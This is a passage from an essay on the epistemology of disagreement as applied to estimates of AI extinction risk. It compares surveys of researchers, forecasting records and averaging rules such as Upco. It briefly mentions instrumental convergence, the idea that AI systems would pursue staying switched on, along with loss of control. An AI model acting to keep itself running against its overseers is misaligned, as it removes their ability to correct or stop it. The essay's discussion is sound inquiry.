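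Arguments are a poor guide here, even for insiders. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, including a warning by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Lower estimates are more common, at least among people who publish AI research, though that is weaker evidence if many of them took their opinion from one another. People on both sides have strong credentials. Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so a protester who cites Hinton's prizes also has to take LeCun's into account.

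A credential also covers only so much. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgement on matters outside their field, as the chemist Linus Pauling did about vitamin C. Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, brings a similar charge against AI researchers: they specialise in some branch such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts on AI safety any more than writing software makes someone an expert on cybersecurity. (Under Independence, Yampolskiy's own estimate of 99% is no reason to dismiss the point.)

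Ballantyne also discusses questions that span several fields, and extinction from AI is one. Its probability is roughly the product of three others: that people build AI capable of causing it, that they then lose control, and that everyone dies as a result. Someone who puts these at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.18. Skill in machine learning helps in estimating the first and part of the second. But AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome whether or not they were told to assume machines that outdo people at everything. So they and the more confident protesters probably disagree mainly about what happens *after* such machines exist. That also depends on security, politics, and how hard it is to kill eight billion people, and having written a paper on image recognition does little to qualify someone to judge any of these.

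Field's survey gives some idea of how much AI researchers know about the arguments for worrying. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Another was scalable oversight, ways of supervising systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

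This evidence gives protesters some support, but not much. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of this correlation may arise because worried people read more about safety. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field concedes that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

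A sceptic could also object that not knowing a field's vocabulary matters only if the field has something to teach, and that an astronomer is no worse a judge of the planets for being unable to define an astrological house. The protester can't reply that instrumental convergence is true, because that is part of what is in dispute. But the protester can say that someone who has met an argument and rejected it is better placed to judge than someone who has never met it, even if the argument is bad. That seems right to me as a general rule, but it helps the protester only up to a point, because 29% of the respondents who knew instrumental convergence still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own.

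Safety researchers have gaps in their knowledge as well. Those in Field's sample knew more about the arguments for concern but less about some of the harder parts of machine learning. An activist who has learned mainly from safety researchers may well have the same gaps.

### Who has predicted AI well

Goldman's test of past judgements is the most useful one here, since AI has changed quickly enough to show who saw it coming. The 2022 tournament contained 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers when the organisers checked the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

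| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

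Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more than the domain experts. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' better forecasts on AI are not enough to show that they understand it better or that we should believe their greater worry about extinction. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and they were less accurate on both. Perhaps some of their success with AI came from expecting technology in general to move fast. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

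Forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk, which is the most important result for premise 2. A critic therefore can't cite the superforecasters' record as a reason to give their 0.38% special trust, and a protester can't cite their mistakes about mathematics benchmarks as evidence that extinction is more likely.

Steinhardt's forecasting contests, held from 2021 to 2023, had a similar pattern. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was among the best calibrated, which is weak evidence that people can judge AI progress without a doctorate.

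Experts have gone on underestimating AI since then. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's standing panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* records. (That was five problems out of fifteen, so one shouldn't make too much of it.)

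The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. In September 2026 AI solved one of them with a computer-checked proof, as Quanta Magazine reported. One event doesn't prove that 20% was a foolish estimate. The forecasters may also have been considering the rule for what counts as a solution, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. The Clay Mathematics Institute must first accept the solution, at least two years after publication.

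Superforecasters have at least been correcting their forecasts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they by then expected human-level AI slightly sooner than the experts, with a median forecast of 2047 compared with 2050.

Nobody seems to have tested protesters as forecasters. The closest test is a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Most had some experience with AI, usually five years or less, and three quarters put the chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as extinction above 10%. They predicted AI's abilities well, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems,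 their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high on a coding benchmark (88% against an actual 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%).

They were worse at predicting how the world would respond. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

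A well-informed activist may be as good as most experts at predicting what AI will be able to do. But no group has a track record of predicting whether people will keep control of AI, or whether everyone will die if they don't.

### Money and selection

Under Independence, you may discount someone's opinion because they have an interest in the answer, provided you don't infer the interest from the answer they give. Employees of AI companies have a reason to find the work safe, since their salaries and shares depend on it continuing. But safety researchers have careers that depend on there being a danger. You can attribute either motive to anybody whose job involves AI, so the mere existence of a motive doesn't favour one side.

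Some evidence that the motive affects people's judgments would be better, and Field's survey contains little. On a scale from 1 to 5, industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27 when asked whether they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The difference is small, and fewer than twenty respondents came from industry. Industry respondents also rejected the idea that safety work wastes time more firmly than academics did, and even slightly more firmly than safety researchers did.

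Selection is a stronger reason to discount someone's opinion. It weakens the evidence from worried safety researchers, and also from unworried people who chose to build advanced AI after hearing the warnings, since people who expect AI to kill everyone seldom take jobs making it more powerful. Opinions that changed after someone entered a field are more informative, especially if the change was inconvenient. Hinton, for example, spent decades developing neural networks before warning about them. A safety researcher who came to think the danger was small, and said so, would deserve the same credit.

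Protesters are the group most strongly selected for believing the risk is high, since hardly anyone chains a door shut over a risk they consider negligible. Someone who has gone to jail for a belief, as Kaufmyn did, or fasted for 30 days, as Reichstadter did, also has a strong motive not to discover that it was exaggerated. These are reasons for protesters to trust their own judgement somewhat less, though they don't make the belief false. Protesters can recognise them without first agreeing that the risk is low.

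### Whether anyone is really a peer

The philosopher Nathan King doubts that there are many peers. *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism* (Jackson, 2021) explains his argument that a peer disagreement requires two people who have the same evidence, are about equally reliable at assessing it, and really disagree rather than just use words differently. You also need good reason to think that these conditions hold. Protesters and researchers plainly fail the first condition. They have read different things and know different people, and some researchers have seen unreleased systems that no protester has.

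Jackson replies that nothing important depends on an exact match. You should move towards someone's opinion slightly more than you would for a peer if they are slightly more reliable than you, and slightly less if they are slightly less reliable. Cosker-Rowland also thinks approximate peers are enough. Vavova adds that it matters how good your reason is for thinking someone a peer, since a weak reason may call for only a small loss of confidence.

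King's doubt also applies to claims of superiority, which makes it hard to use as a reason not to defer. Jonathan Matheson, whose book is discussed in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, observes that in everyday disagreements it is often unclear whether people are peers, and no clearer which of them is better placed. A protester who can't show that a researcher is a peer usually can't show that the researcher is worse placed either.

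An informed activist should therefore treat the typical machine-learning researcher as roughly a peer on extinction, one who knows more about how the systems work but often less about the arguments about losing control. A protester who has read a few articles should treat the researcher as a superior. Premise 2 is therefore approximately right, but it can't be applied to machine-learning researchers alone. Safety researchers and superforecasters qualify on similar grounds, and so does anyone with a comparable claim to have studied the question, whether their estimates are high or low. Including these people helps a protester who puts the risk at 20% far more than one who puts it at 90%.

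## Conciliationism and how far a confident protester should move

You and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to the dinner bill and split it evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you haven't, each of you has been right equally often. Tonight neither of you is more tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither feels surer than usual. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, concludes that you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. It's hard to see what you could say in favour of $43 except that it was your answer.

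Premise 3, that you should move your credence towards those of peers and superiors who disagree, gets most of its appeal from cases like the following. Two weather forecasters with equal training and equal records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% while the other puts it at 45%. If you had asked them that morning who would more likely be mistaken if they disagreed, each would have said that both were equally likely to be. Each now finds their own argument convincing, but they both knew in advance that they would, so the feeling is no reason to change that answer.

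Being very sure doesn't justify ignoring a peer's disagreement either. In another of Christensen's cases, your friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and to find the ticket's number you have to add three six-digit figures. You add them, see no match with the winning number, and are 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she adds them and gets the winning number. Your confidence was reasonable, but one of you has added wrong, and it could easily be you. Likewise, a protester who puts extinction at 90% can't ignore a peer merely because 90% is high.

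Christensen uses a medical example to answer people who say that reasonable people can simply differ on the same evidence. In it, you are 65% confident in one diagnosis and an equally good colleague is 65% confident in the other. Your diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. It would be wrong to order the treatment while granting that your colleague's opinion has just as much support as yours. If your colleague were slightly *more* reliable than you, you should go with your colleague's diagnosis, which means moving more than halfway. Christensen reasons that you should therefore move about halfway toward the view of someone exactly as reliable as you.

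### Elga's argument for equal weight

The **equal weight view** is the form of conciliationism that gives a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga defends it by asking what would happen if you gave your own opinion a little more weight. Suppose you and a friend judge who won each of a long series of horse races, without ever learning the results, and you start out thinking that you are equally good at it. If you may be 70% confident that you are right each time you disagree, then after a hundred disagreements you should expect to have been right in about seventy of them, and so you should be almost certain that you are the better judge. But you can't learn that you are the better judge just by comparing your answers with your friend's.

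The argument is just as strong if you are the better judge, because comparing answers gives you no evidence that you are. It also counts against a developer who meets a series of worried researchers and rates each one as slightly less reliable than the last.

More precisely, Elga holds that once you learn of the disagreement, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given before thinking the question through, conditional on the circumstances in which you ended up disagreeing. Independence is the reason for using the earlier probability. That probability needn't be 50%, so the rule also covers disagreements with superiors and inferiors. It also allows for both of you being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Janice and Danny, who know that when their answers to a maths problem differ, each is right 40% of the time and both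 are wrong the other 20%. Danny should then be 40% confident in his answer, not 50%. Similarly, if a protester says 90% and a researcher says 5%, the best estimate may well be some third number.

### Three rules for meeting in the middle

Weber says the standard interpretation of "give your peer's opinion equal weight" is to take the average of the two opinions. He also mentions a weaker conciliatory view, on which you have to give a peer's opinion only some weight. On that view, a protester who puts the risk of extinction at 90% would have to move very little after meeting a researcher who puts it at 5%. If the protester gave the researcher's opinion a tenth of the weight, the protester's estimate would fall to 81.5%.

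Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that even giving a peer's credence full equal weight doesn't determine what the updated credence should be. On their account, equal weight requires that the result depend only on the credences, not on whose they are. Many formulas meet that condition, and three of them give noticeably different answers when a protester puts the risk of extinction at 90% and one peer puts it at 5%.

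The plain average adds the two credences, *p* and *q*, and halves the total:

(*p* + *q*) / 2 = (0.90 + 0.05) / 2 = 47.5%

This makes sense if you have both looked at the same evidence, one of you has judged it correctly, and you can't tell which. Your 90% and the other person's 5% then each have a 50% chance of being right.

The other two rules work with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A credence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, or 9, and a credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. The geometric mean of the odds multiplies them and takes the square root:

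√(9 × 1/19) ≈ 0.69, which is a credence of about 41%

Easwaran and colleagues prefer a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", which multiplies the odds and leaves out the square root:

9 × 1/19 ≈ 0.47, which is a credence of about 32%

In terms of credences, the formula is *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

Upco assumes that each person's opinion rests on separate evidence. In Christensen's example, a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage asks a colleague to work it out independently, and the colleague is 96% sure of the same dosage. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, which is absurd, since the colleague has just confirmed the dosage. Upco raises the doctor's confidence to above 99.8%. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. It is harmful when the opinions aren't separate. If two protesters at 90% compared notes, Upco would move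 both to about 99%, even if they had got their estimates from the same podcast.

The geometric mean suits people who share their evidence. Suppose an event is three times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't, and the protester and the researcher both hear about it and agree on what it shows. The geometric mean gives them 67% whether they update on the event before or after combining their opinions. The plain average gives 55% if they update first and 73% if they combine first. This is awkward because the order of the calculations isn't evidence about AI, and Wilson raises this kind of problem for Elga's version of the view in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*. Upco gives 59% if they combine first and 81% if both update first, because updating first counts the event twice.

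Upco's result also depends on what credence somebody with no evidence would have. In its simple form, Upco sets this at 50%, so the researcher's 5% counts as strong evidence against extinction and the combined figure is 32%. But perhaps two people who knew nothing specific about AI should start much lower. Easwaran and colleagues allow for this by dividing out the shared starting odds. If the protester and the researcher would both have started at 20%, the combined figure is 65%. If they would have started at 5%, the researcher's 5% is not evidence either way, and the protester stays at 90%. If they would have started at 1%, the researcher's 5% is evidence *for* extinction, and the protester should go up to 98%.

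This makes Upco a poor rule for AI risk. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that for opinions about objective chances, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours, so laypeople can sometimes use it to settle disputes between experts. But nobody has past trials of extinction to pool. Protesters and researchers have read many of the same arguments, and much of their disagreement is about what probability to start from before reading them. The plain average and the geometric mean both fit better, and the choice between them makes little difference for a protester at 90% and a peer at 5%.

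The choice of averaging rule matters more when the peer's estimate is tiny. However low that estimate is, its plain average with the protester's 90% can't fall below 45%. With a peer at one in a million, the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.3%. But the geometric mean can be too sensitive to low estimates, because a single peer who answers exactly 0% brings it to zero, whatever anyone else thinks. Upco has the same problem. Some people in the AI Impacts survey and the 2022 tournament did answer 0%, and it would be strange if one such answer could determine everyone's estimate.

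### What changes with many peers

Christensen imagines an ordinary diner whose answer differs from the one that 17 arithmetic whizzes all agree on. The diner would be grossly irrational to stay as confident as before. The number of people on each side should therefore matter, but the rules differ in how they take it into account.

The simplest method, averaging with each new peer in turn, doesn't work because the result depends on the order in which the protester meets them. Suppose a protester at 90% meets a machine-learning researcher at 5% and a safety researcher at 25%. If the machine-learning researcher comes first, the protester moves to 47.5% and then to about 36%. If the safety researcher comes first, the protester moves to 57.5% and then to about 31%. Averaging all three estimates at once gives 40%. When the protester averages in turn, the last peer's estimate gets half the weight,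 and the protester's original estimate and those of all earlier peers share the other half. A protester could therefore keep a high estimate by talking to the most worried people last.

Easwaran and colleagues discuss the philosopher Stewart Cohen's remedy, which is to keep a running average of the credences of everyone you have met. The result is the same whatever order you meet them in, but you have to remember how many people have influenced your opinion on each question, which hardly anyone does. Upco doesn't depend on order either, because it multiplies credences instead of averaging them.

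If the protester meets 99 independent peers who all say 5%, the plain average over all hundred people is about 5.9%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 5.3%. Upco gives a probability with 125 zeros after the decimal point. That would be the right response to 99 separate bodies of evidence, each pointing strongly the same way. The example shows why nobody should use Upco on a group whose members share much of their evidence, for instance because they went to the same conferences.

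A protester may well feel that months of careful thought should count for more than one part in a hundred. Elga rejects this complaint, arguing that if 99 people whom you count as your equals at arithmetic have independently reached a different answer from yours, you should be extremely confident that they are right. He admits that letting numbers swamp your own judgment like this is a little odd, but says that we should learn to live with it.

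But his reply depends on the 99 peers having reached their estimates independently. Suppose they all took their 5% from the same article without looking into the matter themselves. Then the protester has met one opinion 99 times and should move to 47.5%, not 5.9%. Real groups fall between these two cases. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if you think five partly dependent peers are worth about three independent ones, you can give each three-fifths of the usual weight. With five independent peers at 5%, the plain average brings the protester down to 19%. If the five count as three, the average is 26%.

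AI researchers are not independent of each other. They learn from the same textbooks, work in the same few places, and hear the same famous people say that the danger is real or that it is nonsense. Protesters are not independent of each other either, and are probably less so than researchers because their groups are so small. When a critic cites a thousand researchers or a protester cites a hundred fellow activists, the number of independent opinions is lower in both cases, and nobody has measured how much lower.

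People also count opinions twice without noticing. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people update on each other's opinions, and then a third person meets them, treats their new opinions as independent, and ends up too confident. A protester can make a similar mistake and end up not confident enough. Most protesters have known for years that many researchers are less worried than they are. If a protester's own reading of the arguments suggested 97%, and they came down to 90% out of respect for the researchers, averaging the 90% with the researchers' estimates would count the same researchers twice. The protester should average the 97% instead. This makes little difference to the result here, but a protester who claims to have already allowed for the experts should be able to say what their estimate was before they did.

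### Superiors

When someone knows more than you, you should move more than halfway toward their estimate. Elga uses "expert" to mean an advisor whose probability you would adopt, whatever it is. His example is a weather forecaster: if she gives a 60% chance, so do you. A protester who treated a researcher this way would move from 90% to the researcher's 5%.

Hardly anybody deserves complete trust. Elga would believe his weather forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. When an advisor is better placed to judge but not completely trusted, the advisor's opinion should get most of the weight, but not all of it. Suppose a protester who has read a few articles puts the risk at 90%, and a researcher puts it at 5%. If the protester thinks the researcher is four times as likely to have judged the matter well, the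 researcher's estimate gets four-fifths of the weight. The weighted average is 22%, which is far below the protester's estimate but more than four times the researcher's.

### The mean and the median

Critics of the protesters usually quote the researchers' median of 5%, but it isn't obvious that a conciliating protester should move towards the median. In the earlier example of the cracked wall, the five engineers had credences of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. If you would adopt the estimate of whichever engineer has judged the house best, but have no idea which one that is, each has a one-in-five chance of being the engineer to follow. Your credence should then be the sum of the estimates, each weighted by one-fifth. This is the mean, 0.12, rather than the median, 0.05.

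The difference can change what you do. Suppose you would lose $100,000 if the house sank, and someone offers to insure you against that for $8,000. At a probability of 0.05 your expected loss is $5,000, so the insurance is a bad buy, but at 0.12 it is $12,000, so the insurance is worth buying. When the possible loss is very large, you need to take the most worried engineer's estimate into account.

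The AI researchers' mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, and their median was 5%. A critic who wants protesters to average their opinion with those of their peers is therefore committed to using the mean rather than the median. If the protester averages with 99 randomly chosen AI Impacts respondents, the likely result is about 17%. It would be 5.9% if every respondent had given the median answer.

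A few careless answers can pull up the mean. Some people may type 50% when they mean that they don't know. A critic may give the high answers less weight if the critic can show that they were careless without assuming that they are too high. A protester may discount answers of 0% on the same grounds, provided the argument doesn't assume that they are too low.

### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

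Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, and those who reject it are as clever and well informed as those who accept it. As Brian Weatherson observes, the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, so it seems to apply to itself. If you should give up a belief when your peers dispute it, you should give up conciliationism too.

Christensen accepts part of this. He told the interview site 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He added that he suspected he was still a bit more confident in it than he should be by its own standard.

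The philosopher Jonathan Dixon argued in 2024 that there is "no hope" for conciliationism. He says conciliationists can't rescue the view by refining it, because peers will dispute the refined version too. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) replies that the view has four parts: a claim about who counts as a peer, the rule of Independence, the claim that peers' opinions deserve equal weight, and the claim that evidence of your own unreliability should change what you believe about the original question. Justin says Dixon's argument counts against only the last part, and only if that part is read as requiring you to suspend belief whenever a peer disagrees.

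Nothing so drastic follows if you work with credences. Suppose eight philosophers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism, two have a credence of 0.1, and all ten adopt the average. They end up at 0.66, less sure than most of them were, but still thinking the view more likely true than false. Justin's own example also has many peers who are fairly positive and a few strong dissenters.

Justin shows that conciliationism *can* survive being applied to itself, which answers the objection that it can't. Whether it does depends on what philosophers actually think, and he doesn't claim that their views are divided in a way that lets it survive. He also doesn't endorse averaging, and he leaves open the wider question of how evidence that you may have reasoned badly should affect your beliefs. So the objection still leaves premise 3 less certain than the restaurant case suggests.

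This objection helps a protester less than it may seem. Somebody who doubts premise 3 *because* good philosophers dispute it is lowering their confidence in response to disagreement from capable people, which is what premise 3 requires. A protester can avoid this by using the objection only to show that the rule is incoherent, without ever accepting the rule. But then the protester needs another explanation of why you shouldn't insist on $43.

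### Spinelessness

A second objection is that conciliationists can't hold on to any conviction, because somebody sensible always disagrees. Elga replies that such people often aren't your peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about many related questions, so Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer. That reply doesn't help a protester much, since the two sides on AI have more in common than Ann and Beth do.

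Fritz's *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) argues that conciliationism has a consequence for morality that is hard to accept. Suppose that a man who seems as thoughtful as you thinks it fine to torture a stranger for fun. To avoid revising your own opinion, you might treat the dispute as being about torture alone and cite his other terrible moral opinions as independent grounds for distrusting him. But a dogmatist could dismiss any opponent in that way. You might instead treat the dispute as being about morality in general, and say that setting all moral opinions aside leaves you no grounds for trusting him. But the two of you still agree about many ordinary moral matters, such as keeping promises, and that agreement is a reason to trust his judgment. Fritz concludes that a conciliationist has to become less sure that torture for fun is wrong.

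This is a good reason to doubt that conciliationism holds for every kind of belief, but it does little to defend an estimate of 90%. Most people are far surer that torture is wrong than anyone should be of a forecast of what machines will do, and a forecaster who lowers an estimate from 90% after hearing from other forecasters hasn't betrayed anything. Fritz's argument would protect a protester's moral convictions, such as the conviction that no company may gamble with everyone's life without asking. Those convictions matter to whether the protest was right, but they don't support a high estimate of extinction risk.

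### Scepticism

If disagreement means we must lose confidence, we may end up knowing very little about anything controversial. Christensen replies that disagreement isn't spread evenly. Informed people agree about most of mathematics and science and nearly all everyday facts, so we can stay confident in those beliefs. They disagree where the evidence is poor or where people are bad at judging it, as in politics and philosophy, and there we should be less confident. He regards this as good news, because other people's opinions give us a way to catch our own mistakes.

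He does see a drawback to conciliating. Inquiry may go better when different people pursue different ideas with more confidence than the evidence warrants, and conciliating would make them pursue those ideas less energetically. This may be a reason to want stubborn people in a research field, but it is a much weaker reason to want them in a blockade.

The evidence about extinction from AI is very poor, so Christensen's view implies a good deal of doubt. That doubt doesn't justify acting as though AI were safe, just as not knowing whether a bridge will hold doesn't justify crossing it as though it were safe. Christensen expects that taking disagreement seriously will mostly move people away from both ends of the scale, so people who are sure that AI will kill everyone and people who are sure that it won't would both have to become less sure.

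### Where a conciliating protester ends up

The table shows what happens to a protester at 90% who takes each of the groups from the surveys as peers. The middle columns suppose that the protester meets one typical member, who gives the group's median. The last column takes a plain average over the protester and every member of the group, using the mean answer for the researchers and safety leaders. For the two tournament groups it uses the median instead, so those two figures are probably too low. (Only about 30 of the tournament's 80 experts were AI experts.)

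| Peers | Median estimate | One peer: plain average | One peer: geometric mean of odds | One peer: Upco | Whole group: plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 45.2% | 16% | 3% | 1.4% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | 46.5% | 35% | 22% | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 47.5% | 41% | 32% | 16% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 57.5% | 63% | 75% | 35% |

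The figures for a single peer are the least realistic, because a protester who has met one researcher knows there are thousands more. The last column is a better guide, though it treats the members of each group as independent and so somewhat overstates how far the protester should move. Safety researchers and superforecasters have about as good a claim to be peers as machine-learning researchers do, so a protester can't choose the last row and ignore the first, nor can a critic do the reverse. Giving the four groups equal weight gives about 13% if you use means where they exist, and about 8% if you use medians throughout.

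So a protester who starts at 90% and accepts premise 3 should end up at roughly 10%. The figure is rough because the groups answered different questions. It should be lower for literal extinction, and lower still for Kaufmyn's one to three years. No reasonable choice of peers leaves the protester near 90%, and hardly any leaves them near zero. To get below 1%, they would have to defer almost entirely to the superforecasters or use Upco on people who aren't independent.

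A protester who begins at 20% has to move much less. Averaging with the AI researchers lowers the estimate to about 16%, and averaging across the four groups lowers it to around 10%, a change of at most a factor of two. The developer who begins at 0.1% has to move proportionally further than either protester, because the same averaging should raise that estimate to roughly 10%, a hundred times the original.

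## Steadfast views and when a protester may keep a high estimate

Averaging a protester's estimate with those of researchers, forecasters and safety experts lowered it from 90% to roughly 10%. Philosophers who hold a steadfast view would resist that revision, but for different reasons, which don't all help the same people. Suppose one protester, Rosa, has spent three years on the technical arguments for expecting AI to kill everyone. She understands them, knows the standard objections and has arrived at 90%. Another, Tom, joined a protest group last spring where everybody said 90%, and now he says it too. They are equally sure, and both know that the typical researcher says 5%.

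Suppose that Rosa has weighed the arguments correctly and that they support 90%. Nobody has established this, and someone else could follow the same arguments just as carefully and conclude that they support 30%. But if steadfast views can't help Rosa even on this assumption, they can't help any protester whose estimate is 90%.

### Kelly on getting the evidence right

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argued that a peer's disagreement is not in itself a good reason to change your mind. The usual argument for changing it is that nothing distinguishes the two of you. Kelly replied that one of you may have weighed the evidence correctly this time and the other incorrectly. Two equally skilled chess players don't always draw, and losing one game doesn't make somebody the worse player. So Rosa could still regard a researcher as her peer while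 thinking that the researcher had made a mistake on this question.

Kelly also suspected that treating a peer's opinion as further evidence means counting the same evidence twice. An insurer that doesn't know how a particular teenager drives has good reason to consider the teenager's age. If the insurer knew exactly how recklessly the teenager drove, the age would add nothing. Likewise, if Rosa has read all the evidence behind a researcher's 5% estimate, the estimate itself may add nothing.

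The number of people who disagree with you can also depend on things that have no bearing on the truth. In one of Kelly's examples, a tyrant kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute, but their arguments remain as good as before. Similarly, if a donor doubled the number of jobs in AI safety research, experts' median estimate of extinction risk might rise even if AI had become no more dangerous.

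On this early view Rosa may keep her 90%, but Tom may not. Kelly accepted that you should defer to people who know the evidence better than you do, or who have studied it carefully when you have only glanced at it, and most researchers are in that position compared with Tom. (Some are in that position compared with Rosa too, if they have worked with systems that she has never seen.)

The weak step is the charge of double counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when a forensic expert concludes that the traces at a crime scene point to the defendant, that conclusion seems to be evidence of guilt beyond the traces themselves. A researcher's 5% is likewise some evidence of how strong the arguments about AI are. Rosa could have misjudged those arguments, so she needs that evidence as much as anyone.

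Kelly admitted that many people he respected rejected his thesis. He imagined giving in one day after a talk at which every questioner thought him wrong, and called this a "craven" capitulation. When he later did change his mind, he had an argument for it. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. Each independently tells her that it is unsound. Even though the proof is sound and she correctly recognised this, she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. And if she has to give way to all of them together, she has to give way a little to the first, because otherwise she could leave each conversation as certain as she entered it.

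Kelly's later position, which he calls the total evidence view, is that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people have made of it. He still rejects the equal weight view, on which the original evidence stops mattering once everyone has an opinion. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, and two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they reach 80%, and on the equal weight view it would then be unreasonable for them to be any less confident. Kelly finds this incredible, and critics of protest groups should too, because it would let Tom and a friend turn two bad estimates into a reasonable one just by comparing notes.

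Christensen replies that the two peers may have responded correctly to each other and still hold an unreasonable opinion, because their initial opinions were unreasonable. This defends the equal weight view against the example, but following the rule doesn't guarantee a reasonable estimate. A protester or researcher who averages correctly may still be wrong to estimate 10%.

The total evidence view also avoids Elga's argument about the horse races, because Kelly agrees that favouring your own answer in every disagreement would be unreasonable. On his view, you may favour it only when you have in fact judged the evidence better.

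Kelly offers no formula, so it is hard to say how much this helps Rosa. He holds that peers' opinions count for more as more peers weigh in, until the original evidence hardly matters, provided that the peers reached their opinions independently. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Each group contained far fewer independent opinions than people. The same is true of AI researchers, but there are thousands of them, so a good many independent opinions probably remain even after a heavy discount. The arguments about AI are also much weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, which Kelly regards as about the strongest single piece of evidence there could be. If Rosa has judged those arguments correctly, she may stay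 above the 10% that averaging gives, but she may not stay at 90%.

Kelly's view gives Tom even less support, because Kelly agrees with the equal weight view about people who have only other people's opinions to go on. Tom is nearly in that position. Most of his evidence is the opinions of his group and of the researchers, so he should end up with roughly the estimate that averaging would give him.

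### Evidence that permits more than one answer

A protester might argue instead that the evidence about AI doesn't justify only one estimate. If one person's estimate is 70% and another's is slightly lower, and both are reasonable given what they know, Kelly sees no reason for either person to change their estimate on meeting the other. He thinks the equal weight view depends on the **uniqueness thesis**, which holds that a body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence rational. Few philosophers of probability would accept this thesis, and many allow any consistent set of starting probabilities. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns what probability to start from, so this defence seems well suited to it.

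This defence is less plausible for large disagreements. Kelly's two people differ slightly, but Rosa and the typical researcher differ by 85 percentage points, and evidence that permitted both estimates would hardly constrain anyone. A protester who uses this defence must also extend it to the developer at 0.1%. It is awkward to grant that his estimate is as reasonable as your own while chaining his door shut because he is being reckless. The defence also protects Tom only if his own evidence permits an estimate of 90%, and that evidence is mostly that his friends say so.

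### Private insight and trust in yourself

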